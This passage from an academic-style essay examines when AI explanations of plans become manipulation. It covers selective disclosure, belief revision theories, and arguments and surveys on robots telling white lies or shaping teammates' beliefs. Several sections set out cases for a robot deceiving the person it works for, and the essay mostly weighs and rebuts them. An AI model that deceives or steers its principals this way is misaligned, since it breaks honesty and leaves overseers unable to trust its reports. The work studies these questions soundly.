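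This doesn't always work. If the two payoffs that A could get on the left are swapped, B's honest announcement rules out the better one, and A still goes right. But when B can bring about an outcome this way, B needs few statements. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that in a game where each player moves n times and always has two options, n disclosures are enough. With ten moves each, the game has over a million possible endings, and B can steer A to any reachable one with ten true statements. Their result depends on how cautious A is. If A knew B's payoffs and trusted B to follow them, A could have worked out what would happen on the right without being told.

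### A laboratory test

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory on people recruited online, who played advisers and investors. Each pair saw in which of the past ten years an invented company had succeeded. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once in that time, and that its yearly chance of success might differ before and after the change. Before the investor estimated the chance of success under the current chief executive, the adviser sent an account of the record consisting of three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it and the chance after it. Only the last number affected anyone's pay, and the adviser could choose the other two to make it fit the record.

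Participants earned £3.50 and could win another £3.75. Investors had a better chance of the bonus the closer their estimates were to the truth. A third of the advisers had the same incentive, a third did better the higher the investor's estimate was, and a third did better the lower it was. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had. In one treatment, with 360 participants, advisers knew the true numbers. In another, also with 360, advisers knew no more than the investors, and the investors were aware of this.

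Advisers moved the estimates in the direction they wanted in both treatments. The second treatment is more striking because the investors had no reason to think their advisers knew better. The effect there was modest. Barron and Fries put it at 4.8 percentage points in *Narrative Persuasion 3* (2025), the registration of a follow-up experiment.

Advisers also behaved much as the theory predicts. Those who wanted a high estimate exaggerated the current chief executive's chances and understated the predecessor's, which made the claim fit the record better. Those who wanted a low estimate did the opposite.

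In another treatment, investors had to choose between a human adviser's account and a computer's. In the first round the computer sent the exact truth, and investors chose the human's account 49 percent of the time. A third of the human advisers had no reason to mislead, so some of the accounts investors chose over the computer's may not have been misleading. In later rounds, the computer always gave the true chance of success under the current chief executive, but Barron and Fries varied how well its other two numbers fitted the record. When those numbers fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account. Advisers who had a reason to mislead also made less extreme claims when they could see that they were competing with a well-fitting account.

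Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, with 90 investors in each group:

- They told investors what their adviser stood to gain.
- They had investors make their own estimate before hearing from the adviser.
- They hid the company's record from the adviser, who could then no longer tailor an account to it.

None of these three measures helped the average investor. When advisers had a reason to mislead, investors' estimates had been off by 15.3 points on average, and each measure changed this error by less than one point. The measured effects are precise to within about two points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

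The first measure reduced the amount that an adviser's lie added to the investor's error from about 9 points to about 5. But telling people about a speaker's interest makes them more suspicious without helping them identify which statements to suspect. Around 30 percent of the accounts from advisers with a reason to mislead were true, and investors who knew about the conflict of interest seem to have distrusted those as well.

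This experiment only partly tests choosing among true statements, because advisers could send any numbers and many lied. The treatment in which advisers didn't know the truth comes closer, because they were choosing among readings they couldn't rule out with certainty. The stakes were also small, and investors got no feedback that might have taught them to be more careful.

Chatbots seem to have a much larger effect. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people who picked it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced it by almost 30. The influence was just as strong when the experimenters presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest.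 Human advisers paid to promote a fund were significantly less effective.

### Selecting for the listener's sake

If choosing statements for their effect is manipulative, it may seem that nobody can explain anything honestly. Every explanation leaves something out, and every good teacher picks examples for their effect on the class.

The answer has to be that it matters which effect the speaker is after. The judge would have no complaint about a prosecutor who designed his test to get as many verdicts right as possible, though he too would be choosing evidence for its effect on her. One can write the corresponding rule for the robot. Suppose that each statement costs the listener k in time and attention. An agent that selects for the listener's sake chooses the set of true statements E that makes

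K(H + E) + k · (number of statements in E)

as small as possible. Suppose also that any order that sends the robot into rubble ends up costing 10, and that k is below 1. In version A, the robot should then say only that north and middle are blocked, for a total of 6 + 2k, because nothing else it could add would change the person's decision. In version B, it should also mention the collapsed wall, because 5 + 3k is less than 6 + 2k. This rule allows the short explanation where it is harmless and forbids it where it isn't. A monotonic explanation, by contrast, needs a third statement even in version A.

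A speaker may have to hold back a lot for the listener's sake. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) studies a well-meaning researcher whose findings a politician will try to explain away, and shows that telling the whole truth can leave a voter worse off than saying nothing. Suppose the voter thinks a policy has a 45 percent chance of working and will support it if the chance reaches 50 percent. The researcher could run a study that always gets the right answer, so the voter expects a negative result 55 percent of the time. By the formula for the best possible fit, the politician can answer a negative result with a reading under which it was 90 percent likely and the policy still has an even chance of working. The voter accepts this reading because it fits the result better than her own. She therefore supports the policy whatever the study finds and is right 45 percent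 of the time, whereas without a study she would have opposed it and been right 55 percent of the time.

The researcher can do better with a less accurate study, one that also comes out negative in seven of every nine cases where the policy works. With this study, a negative result is 90 percent likely from the outset, so the politician can't offer an explanation that fits the result better. The voter opposes the policy after a negative result, supports it after a positive one, and is right 65 percent of the time.

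Jain's researcher and politician both choose what to tell the voter based on how it will affect her vote, but only the researcher is trying to help her vote well. However, anyone can claim to have the researcher's motive. Jain mentions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published only some of its data on vaccination effects, to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. Officials who withheld data because it was embarrassing could have given the same reason.

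The robot in version B also has an excuse of this kind. If k is above 1, perhaps because the commander has a whole operation to run, leaving out the wall is better for the listener. Whether the omission is manipulative then depends on a value of k that the robot itself estimated.

One way to tell the two rules apart is to imagine changing which route the agent prefers while the listener's interest stays the same. In version B, an agent that selects statements for the listener's sake would give the same explanation whichever route it preferred. An agent that selects them to get agreement would say that north and middle are blocked if it wanted to go south, and would add that a wall has collapsed if it wanted to go east. The commander has heard only one explanation, and checking which rule the agent follows requires an audit of its explanations across many cases.

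## The view that the listener must be able to refuse

The commander can't audit the robot's explanations across many cases, but can still tell the robot that it is wrong. Some philosophers would use this ability to disagree to distinguish explaining from manipulating. Someone who explains a plan offers reasons that the other person can weigh and may reject, while a manipulator gets agreement by bypassing or impairing that weighing.

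### Manipulation and reason

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that the dominant view of manipulation in philosophy is false. On this view, a manipulator always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities, which are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, compare options in light of one's beliefs and values, take in new information, and act on the result.

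Manipulators rarely bypass a person's reasoning entirely. Gorin takes an example of this from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a professor into working harder. Everyday manipulators need their victims to reason, as when a skeptical politician quotes Scripture to religious voters and relies on them to infer that he is one of them. The view therefore depends mostly on its second half, in which the manipulator uses someone's reasoning but causes it to go wrong.

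This can happen without a false statement. In another of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old patient demands a scarce treatment that her doctor considers futile. Ninety percent of patients survive it. The doctor, who knows how people react to such figures, tells her that ten percent die, and she refuses the treatment.

People sometimes defend this kind of framing on the grounds that a doctor has to present the figure one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the fact that a robot has to leave something out of its explanation doesn't justify every omission.

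Robert Noggle gave a more exact account of manipulation in 1996. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account but rejects it. According to Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that the manipulator thinks apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. By this account, only version B of the building example is manipulation, because the robot tries to make the person believe that south is the best route, which it knows is false. In version A, it uses the same words to give them a belief it knows is true. A robot that mistakes dust for rubble isn't manipulating anyone either, because it is trying to pass on a true belief.

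Critics object that nagging and emotional blackmail are manipulative but don't trick anyone. Noggle replied in 2025 that they work by getting people to act against their own better judgment, and that acting this way is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this reply will convince people, and describes two accounts with different starting points. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent, in that they don't care whether their influence shows the other person any reasons. Shlomo Cohen doubts that an exact definition is possible, but holds that calling something manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. The formula H + E fits Cohen's description uncomfortably well, since the agent supplies E to produce agreement.

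### Why nobody in model reconciliation says no

Model reconciliation assumes the Success postulate, so the person accepts every edit to their model. They may still find an explanation insufficient, as someone who knows about the collapsed wall would. But they can't reply that they saw a crew walk through the north corridor ten minutes ago and don't believe it is blocked.

Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, make this assumption explicit. In their example, Alice believes that a medical kit is in room B and that Bob wrongly expects to find it in room A. She can inform him that it isn't in room A only if she believes this herself, so the framework enforces truthfulness. But they define the effect of informing him as Alice believing that Bob believes her. If Bob privately thinks she is mistaken, the framework still counts their disagreement as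 resolved. The definition also requires Alice to have the same opinion of the plan at the end as at the beginning, so Bob can't change her mind about it. Shvo and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on Alice thinking that Bob trusts her, and they leave trust to future work.

### Charlie's insomnia

In some formal theories, the listener can refuse. An example from *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) makes them easy to compare. Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. She concludes that both have insomnia. Bob tells her that Charlie doesn't, and gives an explanation in three parts: Charlie is worried, he has a coping strategy, and worried people with a coping strategy don't have insomnia.

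Alice can't consistently believe all of this. The contradiction involves four statements, so she has to give up at least one. The rule about worried people counts as one statement about Charlie and another about Diana. The table shows what happens when she gives up exactly one, and which theories allow it.

| What Alice gives up | What she then thinks about Charlie | AGM | Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari | Vasileiou and Yeoh |
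|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Charlie is worried, he has insomnia | no insomnia | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Charlie has a coping strategy | insomnia | – | allowed | – |
| If Charlie is worried and has a coping strategy, he doesn't have insomnia | insomnia | – | allowed | – |
| Charlie is worried | no opinion | – | allowed | – |

In AGM revision, the Success postulate requires Alice to accept whatever she revises by. If she revises by Bob's whole explanation, she has to keep all three parts of it and can give up only her own rule. If Bob had said only that Charlie doesn't have insomnia, without giving reasons, she would have had to accept that too, but she could have chosen between giving up the rule and giving up her belief that Charlie is worried.

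Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari (2002), in *Explanations, Belief Revision and Defeasible Reasoning*, give new information no such priority, so their theory is a form of *non-prioritized* revision. The listener first adds the explanation to their existing beliefs, even if the result is contradictory. They then find every minimal group of statements that contradict each other and remove at least one statement from each group. A removed statement can be an old belief or part of the explanation. Alice can therefore refuse to believe in the coping strategy and keep thinking that Charlie has insomnia.

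Vasileiou and Yeoh also start by combining the explanation with the existing beliefs. Their *explanation-guided* operator can then remove any set of statements, as long as the rest are consistent and still imply the conclusion. They call the second condition *strong acceptance*. In the example, Alice can reach Bob's conclusion only by keeping everything he said.

The operator does give her more freedom in one respect, because she may give up more than she has to. She might drop the rule about worried people entirely and stop believing that Diana has insomnia, although Bob never mentioned Diana. Vasileiou and Yeoh measure a revision by listing the simple facts a person believes before and after it, then calculating the share of all the listed facts that appear on only one list. The smallest change scores 3/6, and the one that includes Diana scores 4/6. They allow the larger change because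 they think people who receive an explanation rethink the general rule.

Suppose that Charlie lies awake every night and Bob made up the coping strategy. Under AGM or the explanation-guided operator, Alice will believe Bob, and under the latter she may also lose a true belief about Diana. The 2002 theory gives her only a chance to avoid the mistake. A selection rule that represents her preferences among statements determines what she removes, and this rule has no connection to the truth, so she could just as well reject a true explanation. Her freedom to refuse helps her only to the extent that she knows something about Charlie.

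Bob doesn't even need to invent a reason. Vasileiou and Yeoh define an explanation as a consistent set of statements that implies the conclusion and contains nothing unnecessary. By this definition, "Charlie does not have insomnia" explains itself, and they use it that way in one of their examples. Under strong acceptance, Alice must then believe it.

In their informal account of the example, Alice accepts the explanation only if it "stands up to scrutiny". The operator has no step for this scrutiny, so if it is used to model a listener whom an agent is trying to convince, it assumes that the listener already accepts the explanation. They leave the effect of a listener's skepticism to later work. The operator is more fairly read as describing what people do once they trust an explanation. In one of their experiments, participants were told that the explanation came from a trustworthy source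 so that nobody would discard it.

### Claims that need an explanation to be believable

*Credibility-limited* revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues introduced, is a simpler way to allow refusal. The listener has a set of credible statements. They revise their beliefs to include a new statement if it is in the set, and otherwise ignore it.

*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) studies listeners who ignore a claim at first but accept it once they hear more. Most people won't believe someone who says their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, but they may change their minds if they learn that the king visited a local school.

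To represent this, Booth and Varzinczak give each possible world two plausibility ranks instead of one, and lower ranks are more plausible. On hearing a claim, the listener looks at the worlds in which it is true and finds the lowest upper rank among them. They then keep those worlds whose lower rank is no higher than that. The following ranks, chosen for illustration, produce the right behavior:

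| World | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| No school visit, no lunch | 0 | 0 |
| School visit, no lunch | 1 | 1 |
| School visit and lunch | 2 | 2 |
| Lunch without a school visit | 3 | 1 |

In the last world, the "lower" rank is above the "upper" one, which marks the situation as incoherent. The claim about the lunch is true in the last two worlds. The lowest upper rank in those two worlds is 1, and neither has a lower rank of 1 or less, so no world is left and the listener discards the claim. The longer claim, that the king visited the school and the nephew had lunch with him, is true only in the third world. Both ranks there are 2, so the listener accepts this claim.

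The listener has thus accepted a statement that includes the one they rejected. This can't happen in Hansson's version, where everything that follows from a credible statement is also credible. Booth and Varzinczak drop that condition, so an explanation can lead the listener to accept a statement they would reject without it.

A liar can also overcome a listener's doubt by adding an explanation. Someone who walked through the left door this morning might not believe a robot that falsely says the door is blocked. They might believe it if the robot adds that part of the ceiling came down at noon and blocked the door, even though this is a second falsehood.

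### Explanation as an argument with two sides

A listener who can only accept or reject an explanation cannot change the agent's mind. In a real argument, the agent might also turn out to be wrong.

Formal argumentation gives objections a structure. In *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*, Falappa, García and Simari combine the 2002 theory with a system that distinguishes strict rules from *defeasible* ones, which hold unless there is a reason against them. In their example, an agent believes that all metals are solid, then hears an explanation of why mercury is liquid. If it accepts the explanation, it gives up the strict rule but keeps the weaker one that metals are usually solid. Alice could weaken her rule about worried people in the same way and still have a reason to think that Diana has insomnia.

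Defeasible rules can support opposite conclusions, so the system has to compare arguments. Each argument may have counterarguments that defeat it, those may have their own, and so on. An argument stands if every argument that defeats it is itself defeated. If Bob infers the coping strategy from a course that Charlie took, for example, Alice could reply that Charlie stopped doing the exercises, and Bob would then need a counterargument. The system can answer a question with yes, no, undecided, or unknown (when it lacks the vocabulary for the question). The completeness test in model reconciliation has no equivalent of "undecided".

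*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) treats explaining a plan as a negotiation. The user asks why the plan does one thing rather than another. The system turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the planning model, and solves the new problem. The user compares the two plans and can then ask something else. The exchange ends when the user is satisfied with either the explanation or one of the alternative plans. Krarup and colleagues accept that a user may end up convinced that their own plan is better than any of the planner's, which would be a failed explanation in model reconciliation.

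### A test for refusal

The view can be turned into a criterion: there must be beliefs that the person could reasonably hold under which the explanation would fail. To write this formally, let B be a state of belief, including how firmly the person holds each belief, and let B ∘ E be what someone in that state believes after hearing E. An explanation E of a conclusion φ can be refused if

B ∘ E does not imply φ, for at least one reasonable B.

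The word "reasonable" is necessary because someone who thinks that robots always lie would refuse any explanation. No explanation meets the criterion with the explanation-guided operator, since strong acceptance requires φ to follow for every B. Bob's explanation also fails under AGM, because Alice has to accept all of it and it implies its conclusion. It meets the criterion under the 2002 theory, where a close friend of Charlie's could reasonably reject the coping strategy.

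This is compatible with the demand that agreement survive every further truth, because a listener can refuse on the basis of a reasonable but false belief. For example, someone who believes in the service tunnel would reject even the three-edit explanation in version A.

An agent can get around the criterion by fitting its explanation to each listener. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's persuasion process, which may use falsehoods, looks for edits that work on the listener's own model, even if they might fail with somebody else. The criterion should therefore apply to the agent's whole method and require that the agent be unable to get agreement from a listener who holds certain reasonable beliefs. An honest robot with the best plan can't meet this stricter version if listeners accept everything it says, because the full list of differences turns any H into R. The robot can meet it if listeners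 are able to disbelieve what it says, so anyone who adopts the criterion has to give up Success.

### Good arguments and missing facts

Gorin's main objection is that a person can be manipulated without their reasoning being impaired. In one of his cases, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues well for them, wins, and then pursues an environmental program that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones, so the voters had good reasons to support them. In another case, someone plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. They prepare by giving their victim sensible advice and sound arguments, but have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Gorin thinks both people are manipulators because they care only about whether a reason works, and a good reason often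 works best. The cases also count against Noggle, since neither the candidate's arguments nor the advice was meant to produce a bad belief about its subject.

One can reply that being able to refuse is necessary for an honest explanation but not sufficient. The candidate's voters could weigh everything she told them, but not her environmental program, because she kept it in the background.

Version B has the same structure. The statement that north and middle are blocked meets the basic criterion, because someone who knew about the collapsed wall would refuse to go south. The person with the floor plan doesn't know about the wall, so although they are free to refuse, nothing they believe gives them a reason to.

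Dialogue helps here more than a right to refuse alone, because the listener can ask some questions without knowing the missing fact. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three plans and collected 168 questions about them. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action at all. The system answers by forbidding that action and planning again.

Suppose the person in the building asks why the robot is going south at all. Krarup and colleagues assume that both sides largely agree about the starting situation, which isn't true here, but the planner can still look for an alternative in its own model. In version A, the planner finds no other way across. In version B, it finds the east route at a cost of 5, and the person learns that there is a way through where they thought there was a wall.

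This works only if the planner answers from the model it used to choose the route, and shows the result even when it weakens the case for the robot's route. If the designers have hidden their private reasons in the costs, the comparison will show 5 for east and 4.5 for south. The person can then question the 4.5 or tell the robot to go east.

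## The view that a falsehood can be justified by its results

Asking questions and comparing routes take time, which a rescue team may not have. Someone whose main concern is getting people out of the building might judge an explanation only by its results. On this view, if a false statement gets the commander to the right decision faster than a true one, the robot should use the false one. A defender can concede that the statement is dishonest and argue that honesty is one good among several, and that saving a life, or even a few minutes, sometimes matters more.

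### The case for white lies

Under this view, an agent that selects statements for the listener's sake may include false ones. It still minimizes the person's actual cost plus k for each statement.

In version A, the true explanation comes to 6 + 2k, while the false statement that the left door is blocked comes to 6 + k. The false statement also leads the person to approve the right route, with no framing loss. The lie is therefore better by this rule, however small k is.

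*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates explanations by how much they improve people's decisions. It applies this measure to two experiments in which an AI system helped people classify texts. Explanations improved people's decisions about which hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other task, judging the sentiment of a text, most kinds of explanation had little to add to what people could do without them. The paper doesn't recommend lying, but a measure based only on decisions would score a lie as highly as a true explanation if both improved decisions equally.

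Sreedharan and colleagues describe two situations in which a team might benefit from a lie. An agent might shape a teammate's beliefs so that the teammate does something more useful. Or it might tell a *white lie*, a simple false explanation of a good plan, because the true one would take too long to convey or to understand.

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell argued in a 2017 book chapter that robots need to be able to deceive if they are to work closely with people. Isaac told Gizmodo that we tend to use the word "deception" only for acts we already disapprove of. If it means any act intended to misdirect someone, much of it is harmless or kind, such as praising a colleague's haircut. In ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), Kambhampati likewise calls white lies "part of the societal lubricant".

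Bridewell's example of the "Scotty Principle", named after the engineer in *Star Trek*, is closer to planning. An engineer who triples every time estimate looks brilliant when the work is done early, but also protects the supervisor from making plans that a slight delay would wreck. The supervisor may well make better decisions with the false number than with the true one. (This works only until the supervisor notices and starts dividing by three.)

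Isaac also uses an old philosophical case in which a murderer asks a robot where his intended victim is. A robot that can't lie can at best stay silent, while one that can lie could send him the wrong way. Few people would object to the lie, so the case is a good argument against an absolute ban on lying. But it is a poor argument for lying to the person the robot works for, because the commander and the robot are supposed to share the same goals, unlike the murderer and the robot.

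In Isaac and Bridewell's design, truthfulness is a standing norm that certain goals can override. The robot therefore needs a way to decide when a goal is important enough to do so, and a model of what other people believe. Model reconciliation already supplies that model, H.

Bridewell rejects the complaint that a deceptive robot puts false beliefs into people's heads. "We are never forced to believe what we are told," he says, because we weigh the source, the context and the content. That is a fair point about a salesperson in a car lot, but it is less reassuring for someone outside a damaged building who has nothing to check the robot's statement against. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people tend to overtrust explanations, which leaves them vulnerable to deceptive ones that follow all the recommended practices.

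### False models that help people understand

A separate argument comes from the philosophy of science. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, points out that scientists rely on models they know to be false. For example, they treat gas molecules as perfect spheres, and populations of animals as infinite so that chance effects disappear. They don't do this only because the truth is too hard to work out. The equation known as the virial equation describes a gas as precisely as anyone wants, if one adds enough terms, yet scientists still use

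pV = nRT

because it shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related without the distraction of forces between the molecules. Elgin's claim is that such details *ought* to be left out, since too much information hides the pattern that people are trying to understand.

The lie about the door can look like a model of this kind. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Elgin discusses, holds that a false assumption is acceptable if it is about something that doesn't affect the result. In version A, whether the left door works doesn't affect the best way across, because both routes behind it are blocked. Treating the door as blocked removes two complications and still gives the right answer.

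In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that a model should be roughly true, but the false assumptions it uses needn't be. The lie does rather well by this standard too, since the false claim about the door leads to a correct ranking of the routes that are actually open.

The difference is that scientists know their assumptions are false. Nobody who uses the gas law thinks that molecules are spheres, and anyone can look up what the law assumes. Elgin says that using a model correctly requires knowing its assumptions, and that an inaccuracy that helps with one question may mislead with another. A chemist who knows the law's assumptions can therefore switch to a different equation for gases at high pressure. The person who believes that the door is blocked doesn't know to correct that belief, because they don't know it is false.

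The robot could be just as brief without lying by saying, "For crossing the building, treat the left door as blocked." From that one statement, the person would know that this is a simplification made for one purpose. Model reconciliation can't express this, because a fact is either in the person's model or not, and an edit can't mark it as a convenient fiction.

Philosophers disagree about whether the false assumptions in idealizations themselves contribute to understanding. Some, including Elgin and Potochnik, think they do. Others think that only true statements can explain anything and that idealizations merely help people reach those truths. Potochnik reports that both sides require some accuracy, so neither view generally permits an agent to say anything that gets the desired result.

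It can be hard to decide whether a simplification is acceptable. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks whether the distortions in methods for explaining machine learning systems are successful idealizations or deceptive. She finds that leading methods fall short, including those that score how much each input mattered and those that describe what change would have led to a different output. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the designer's dilemma as a choice between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories that are only loosely connected to what the machine did.

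People who receive unmarked simplifications may not regard them as harmless. Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about false or misleading information from ChatGPT, and over-simplification was one of the two most common kinds respondents had encountered.

### A second task behind the door

Suppose that, in version A, a storeroom lies just inside the left door, before the rubble starts. After approving the southern route, the person learns that the storeroom contains a medical kit and has to send someone to fetch it. Going in through the door costs 1. The only other way in is to cut through the outside wall, which costs 8.

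After the true explanation, the person still knows that the door works and sends someone through it, whereas after the lie they order the wall cut open. The robot could correct the lie in time by admitting that the door works, but the person would then believe the original floor plan again, in which the northern route looks best. To justify the southern route, the robot would have to mention both blockages after all.

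| What the robot says | Crossing | Fetching the kit | Statements | Total | Total if k is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "North and middle are blocked" | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 + 2k | 8 |
| "The left door is blocked" | 6 | 8 | 1 | 14 + k | 14.5 |
| The same lie, corrected in time | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 + 4k | 9 |

The lie saves k on the first task and loses 7 on the second. If the second task has probability p, the lie is worthwhile only when 7p is less than k. With k at 0.5, p must be below 1/14. If the robot reliably corrects itself in time, the lie is worthwhile when p is below 1/3, because it saves one statement at first and may need three more later. But the robot has no basis for estimating p, because its model of the person contains only what they believe about the present task.

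A defender of the lie can reply that honest explanations also leave people with false beliefs. If the storeroom were behind the collapsed wall instead, the person would be harmed by not knowing about the collapse, even after hearing the true explanation. This is correct, and someone who judges by results should count that harm too. But the true explanation leaves the person no worse informed about the wall than before, whereas the lie removes their knowledge of a way in.

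Judging by results also has mixed effects in version B. If k is below 1, the robot must still mention the collapsed wall, so it can't hide the route that the person would prefer. But the best message would also include the lie that the left door is blocked, because the total cost would then be 5 + 2k, against 5 + 3k for the fully honest message.

### What people accept in a thought experiment

In their 2018 survey about searching a damaged building, Chakraborti and Kambhampati also put the lie about the door to the 147 participants, whom they recruited online and paid a dollar each. A group of 49 had a human teammate and a group of 48 had a robot teammate. The remaining 50 judged how a robot behaved towards its human teammate. All of them rated their agreement on a five-point scale in three scenarios:

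- In *belief shaping*, the searcher doesn't know where the teammate is heading and falsely reports that an area is already clear, which steers the teammate elsewhere.
- In the *white lie*, the teammate asks about a roundabout route. The searcher says that the left door is blocked, because explaining the real reason would mean listing every pile of rubble.
- In *stigmergy*, which means influencing others by changing the surroundings, the searcher has no key to the left door. They block the teammate's path on the right, so that the teammate has to open the door and take a costlier route.

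The survey then asked whether the behavior would still be fine if the teammate was likely to find out from a replay afterwards.

Participants were divided over belief shaping, and it made little difference who the teammate was or whether they would find out. The white lie was more popular, especially among people with a robot teammate, about 60 percent of whom favored it. When the teammate was likely to find out, a majority no longer favored the lie, except among those lying to a robot. People were undecided about blocking a human teammate's path, more favorable when a robot did the blocking, and most favorable (about 60 percent) when the teammate being blocked was a robot. Support for blocking also fell when the teammate would find out. The true explanation that the planner hadn't used got more support than any of these.

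Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) conclude in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* that the public is positive about lying for the greater good. The paper reports the same survey as the earlier paper, with the same three groups and results, so it adds discussion but no new evidence.

The paper's conclusion makes lying by robots seem more acceptable than the evidence supports. The 60 percent figure is for people lying to a robot, while in model reconciliation the robot does the explaining. The group that judged a robot misleading a human answered much like the group with human teammates. With 48 people, a result of 60 percent could also be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

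The questions favored the lies as well. They stated that the lie achieved its purpose "more effectively" or improved the team's performance, so participants didn't have to consider that it might go wrong. Nobody had to imagine being the person deceived. (The question about blocking a path even called it "untrue information", although the searcher hadn't said anything.)

A survey like this can show which behavior people would condone, but not that the behavior is right or how a commander would react to discovering that a real robot had lied. It is still informative that so many respondents withdrew their approval when the teammate would find out.

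Attitudes also depend on the kind of lie. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study in which Andres Rosero and colleagues asked almost 500 people to rate different kinds of robot deception. Participants accepted a lie that spared someone pain, but not one about the robot's own capabilities. The lie about the door is neither kind, since it concerns the building and only saves the listener some time.

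### Trust, medicine and consent

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that people deal with the same machine many times. They think even well-meant deception is hard to justify over a long relationship unless someone can measure its effect on trust.

The building example allows a rough comparison between what a lie saves and what is lost if it is discovered. Suppose that the robot and the person will search ten more buildings like version A, and that k is 0.5. An honest explanation that the person believes leads to a total cost of 7 per building. A person who no longer believes the robot follows the floor plan into the rubble, at a cost of 10. Losing the person's trust therefore adds 30 to the total cost over the ten buildings, while the lie saves 0.5, so a one-in-sixty chance of discovery is enough to cancel the saving.

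Trust may be slow to return after a lie. Progressive Charlestown's *Forgive or forget* (2023) reports an experiment in which a robotic assistant lied to drivers. Many followed its advice not to speed, often because they assumed it knew more than they did. None of the apologies the researchers tried afterwards fully restored trust. The most effective was a plain "I'm sorry" with no admission of lying. This worried one of the researchers, because such an apology takes advantage of people's assumption that false information from a robot is a malfunction.

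The agent may also be wrong about the facts. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a lie meant to help can cause harm if a sensor is faulty or the agent has overlooked something. They expect people to be much more critical of a robot that chose to lie than of one that made an honest mistake.

Doctors have long practised this kind of deception. The Hippocratic *Decorum* advises them to work calmly, "concealing most things from the patient", because many patients have got worse after hearing what was coming. The nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a patient should get only as much truth "as is good for him". Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their attitude to the robot's teammate is similarly patronizing. They also report that support for such concealment has fallen considerably among doctors and patients.

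Placebos are probably the best medical case for deception, since they can relieve symptoms even though the doctor knows they have no clinical effect of their own. But the ethical guidance that Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite limits them to rare cases in which the condition often responds to placebos, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. Placebos also depend on patients' trust in their doctors, which declines as people learn about the practice. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this *cumulative harm*, which doctors don't notice when deciding about a single patient.

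Another reason the comparison does little to justify the robot's falsehoods is that doctor and patient both expect their unequal relationship to end when the patient recovers and can make independent decisions again. A commander working with a robot has no such recovery to end the inequality between them.

Deception also makes it unclear what a patient has agreed to. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), Britain's highest court held a surgeon liable for not warning a patient of a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis. She did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent in advance and expect that consent to affect the relationship.

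In some settings, taking part comes close to giving such consent. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* argues that whether an AI may lie in a negotiation depends on whether the parties have invited each other's trust, which varies between cultures. Bargainers who expect each other to bluff may not have invited trust, but an agent that explains its plan has, because an explanation is useless to someone who doesn't believe it.

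Advance consent would change what the robot's statements mean to the person. If they know only that the robot sometimes lies for the good of the team, they have less reason to believe anything it says, including true reports of rubble. If they have agreed on something more specific, such as that "blocked" can also mean "no use for this journey", calling the door blocked is no longer a lie. It works like the physicist's description of molecules as spheres. A person who needs the medical kit will know to ask about the door before ordering anyone to cut through a wall.

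## Whether people revise their beliefs as the models assume

Agreeing on what "blocked" means settles the meaning of one sentence, but the formal criteria depend on what the person believes after hearing it. They assume that the person's new model is H + E, the old model with exactly the edits the agent sent. If people also change beliefs that nobody mentioned, H + E doesn't describe what they believe. An explanation can then meet the criteria under H + E but not under the listener's actual beliefs.

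When evidence shows that real people violate the AGM postulates, belief revision theorists have a standard reply, which Camargo (2026) gives in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*. AGM describes *rational* revision, so these people are being irrational and the theory stands. This reply defends AGM as a standard of good reasoning, but it doesn't help model reconciliation, which uses H + E to predict what a particular listener will think.

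### What people change when a rule fails

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, ran three experiments with people they recruited online. Each problem gave participants some rules and facts, followed by information that contradicted what these implied. There were three types:

- In Type I, a single rule fails. People with a fever have a high temperature, and Maria had a fever, but her temperature was not high.
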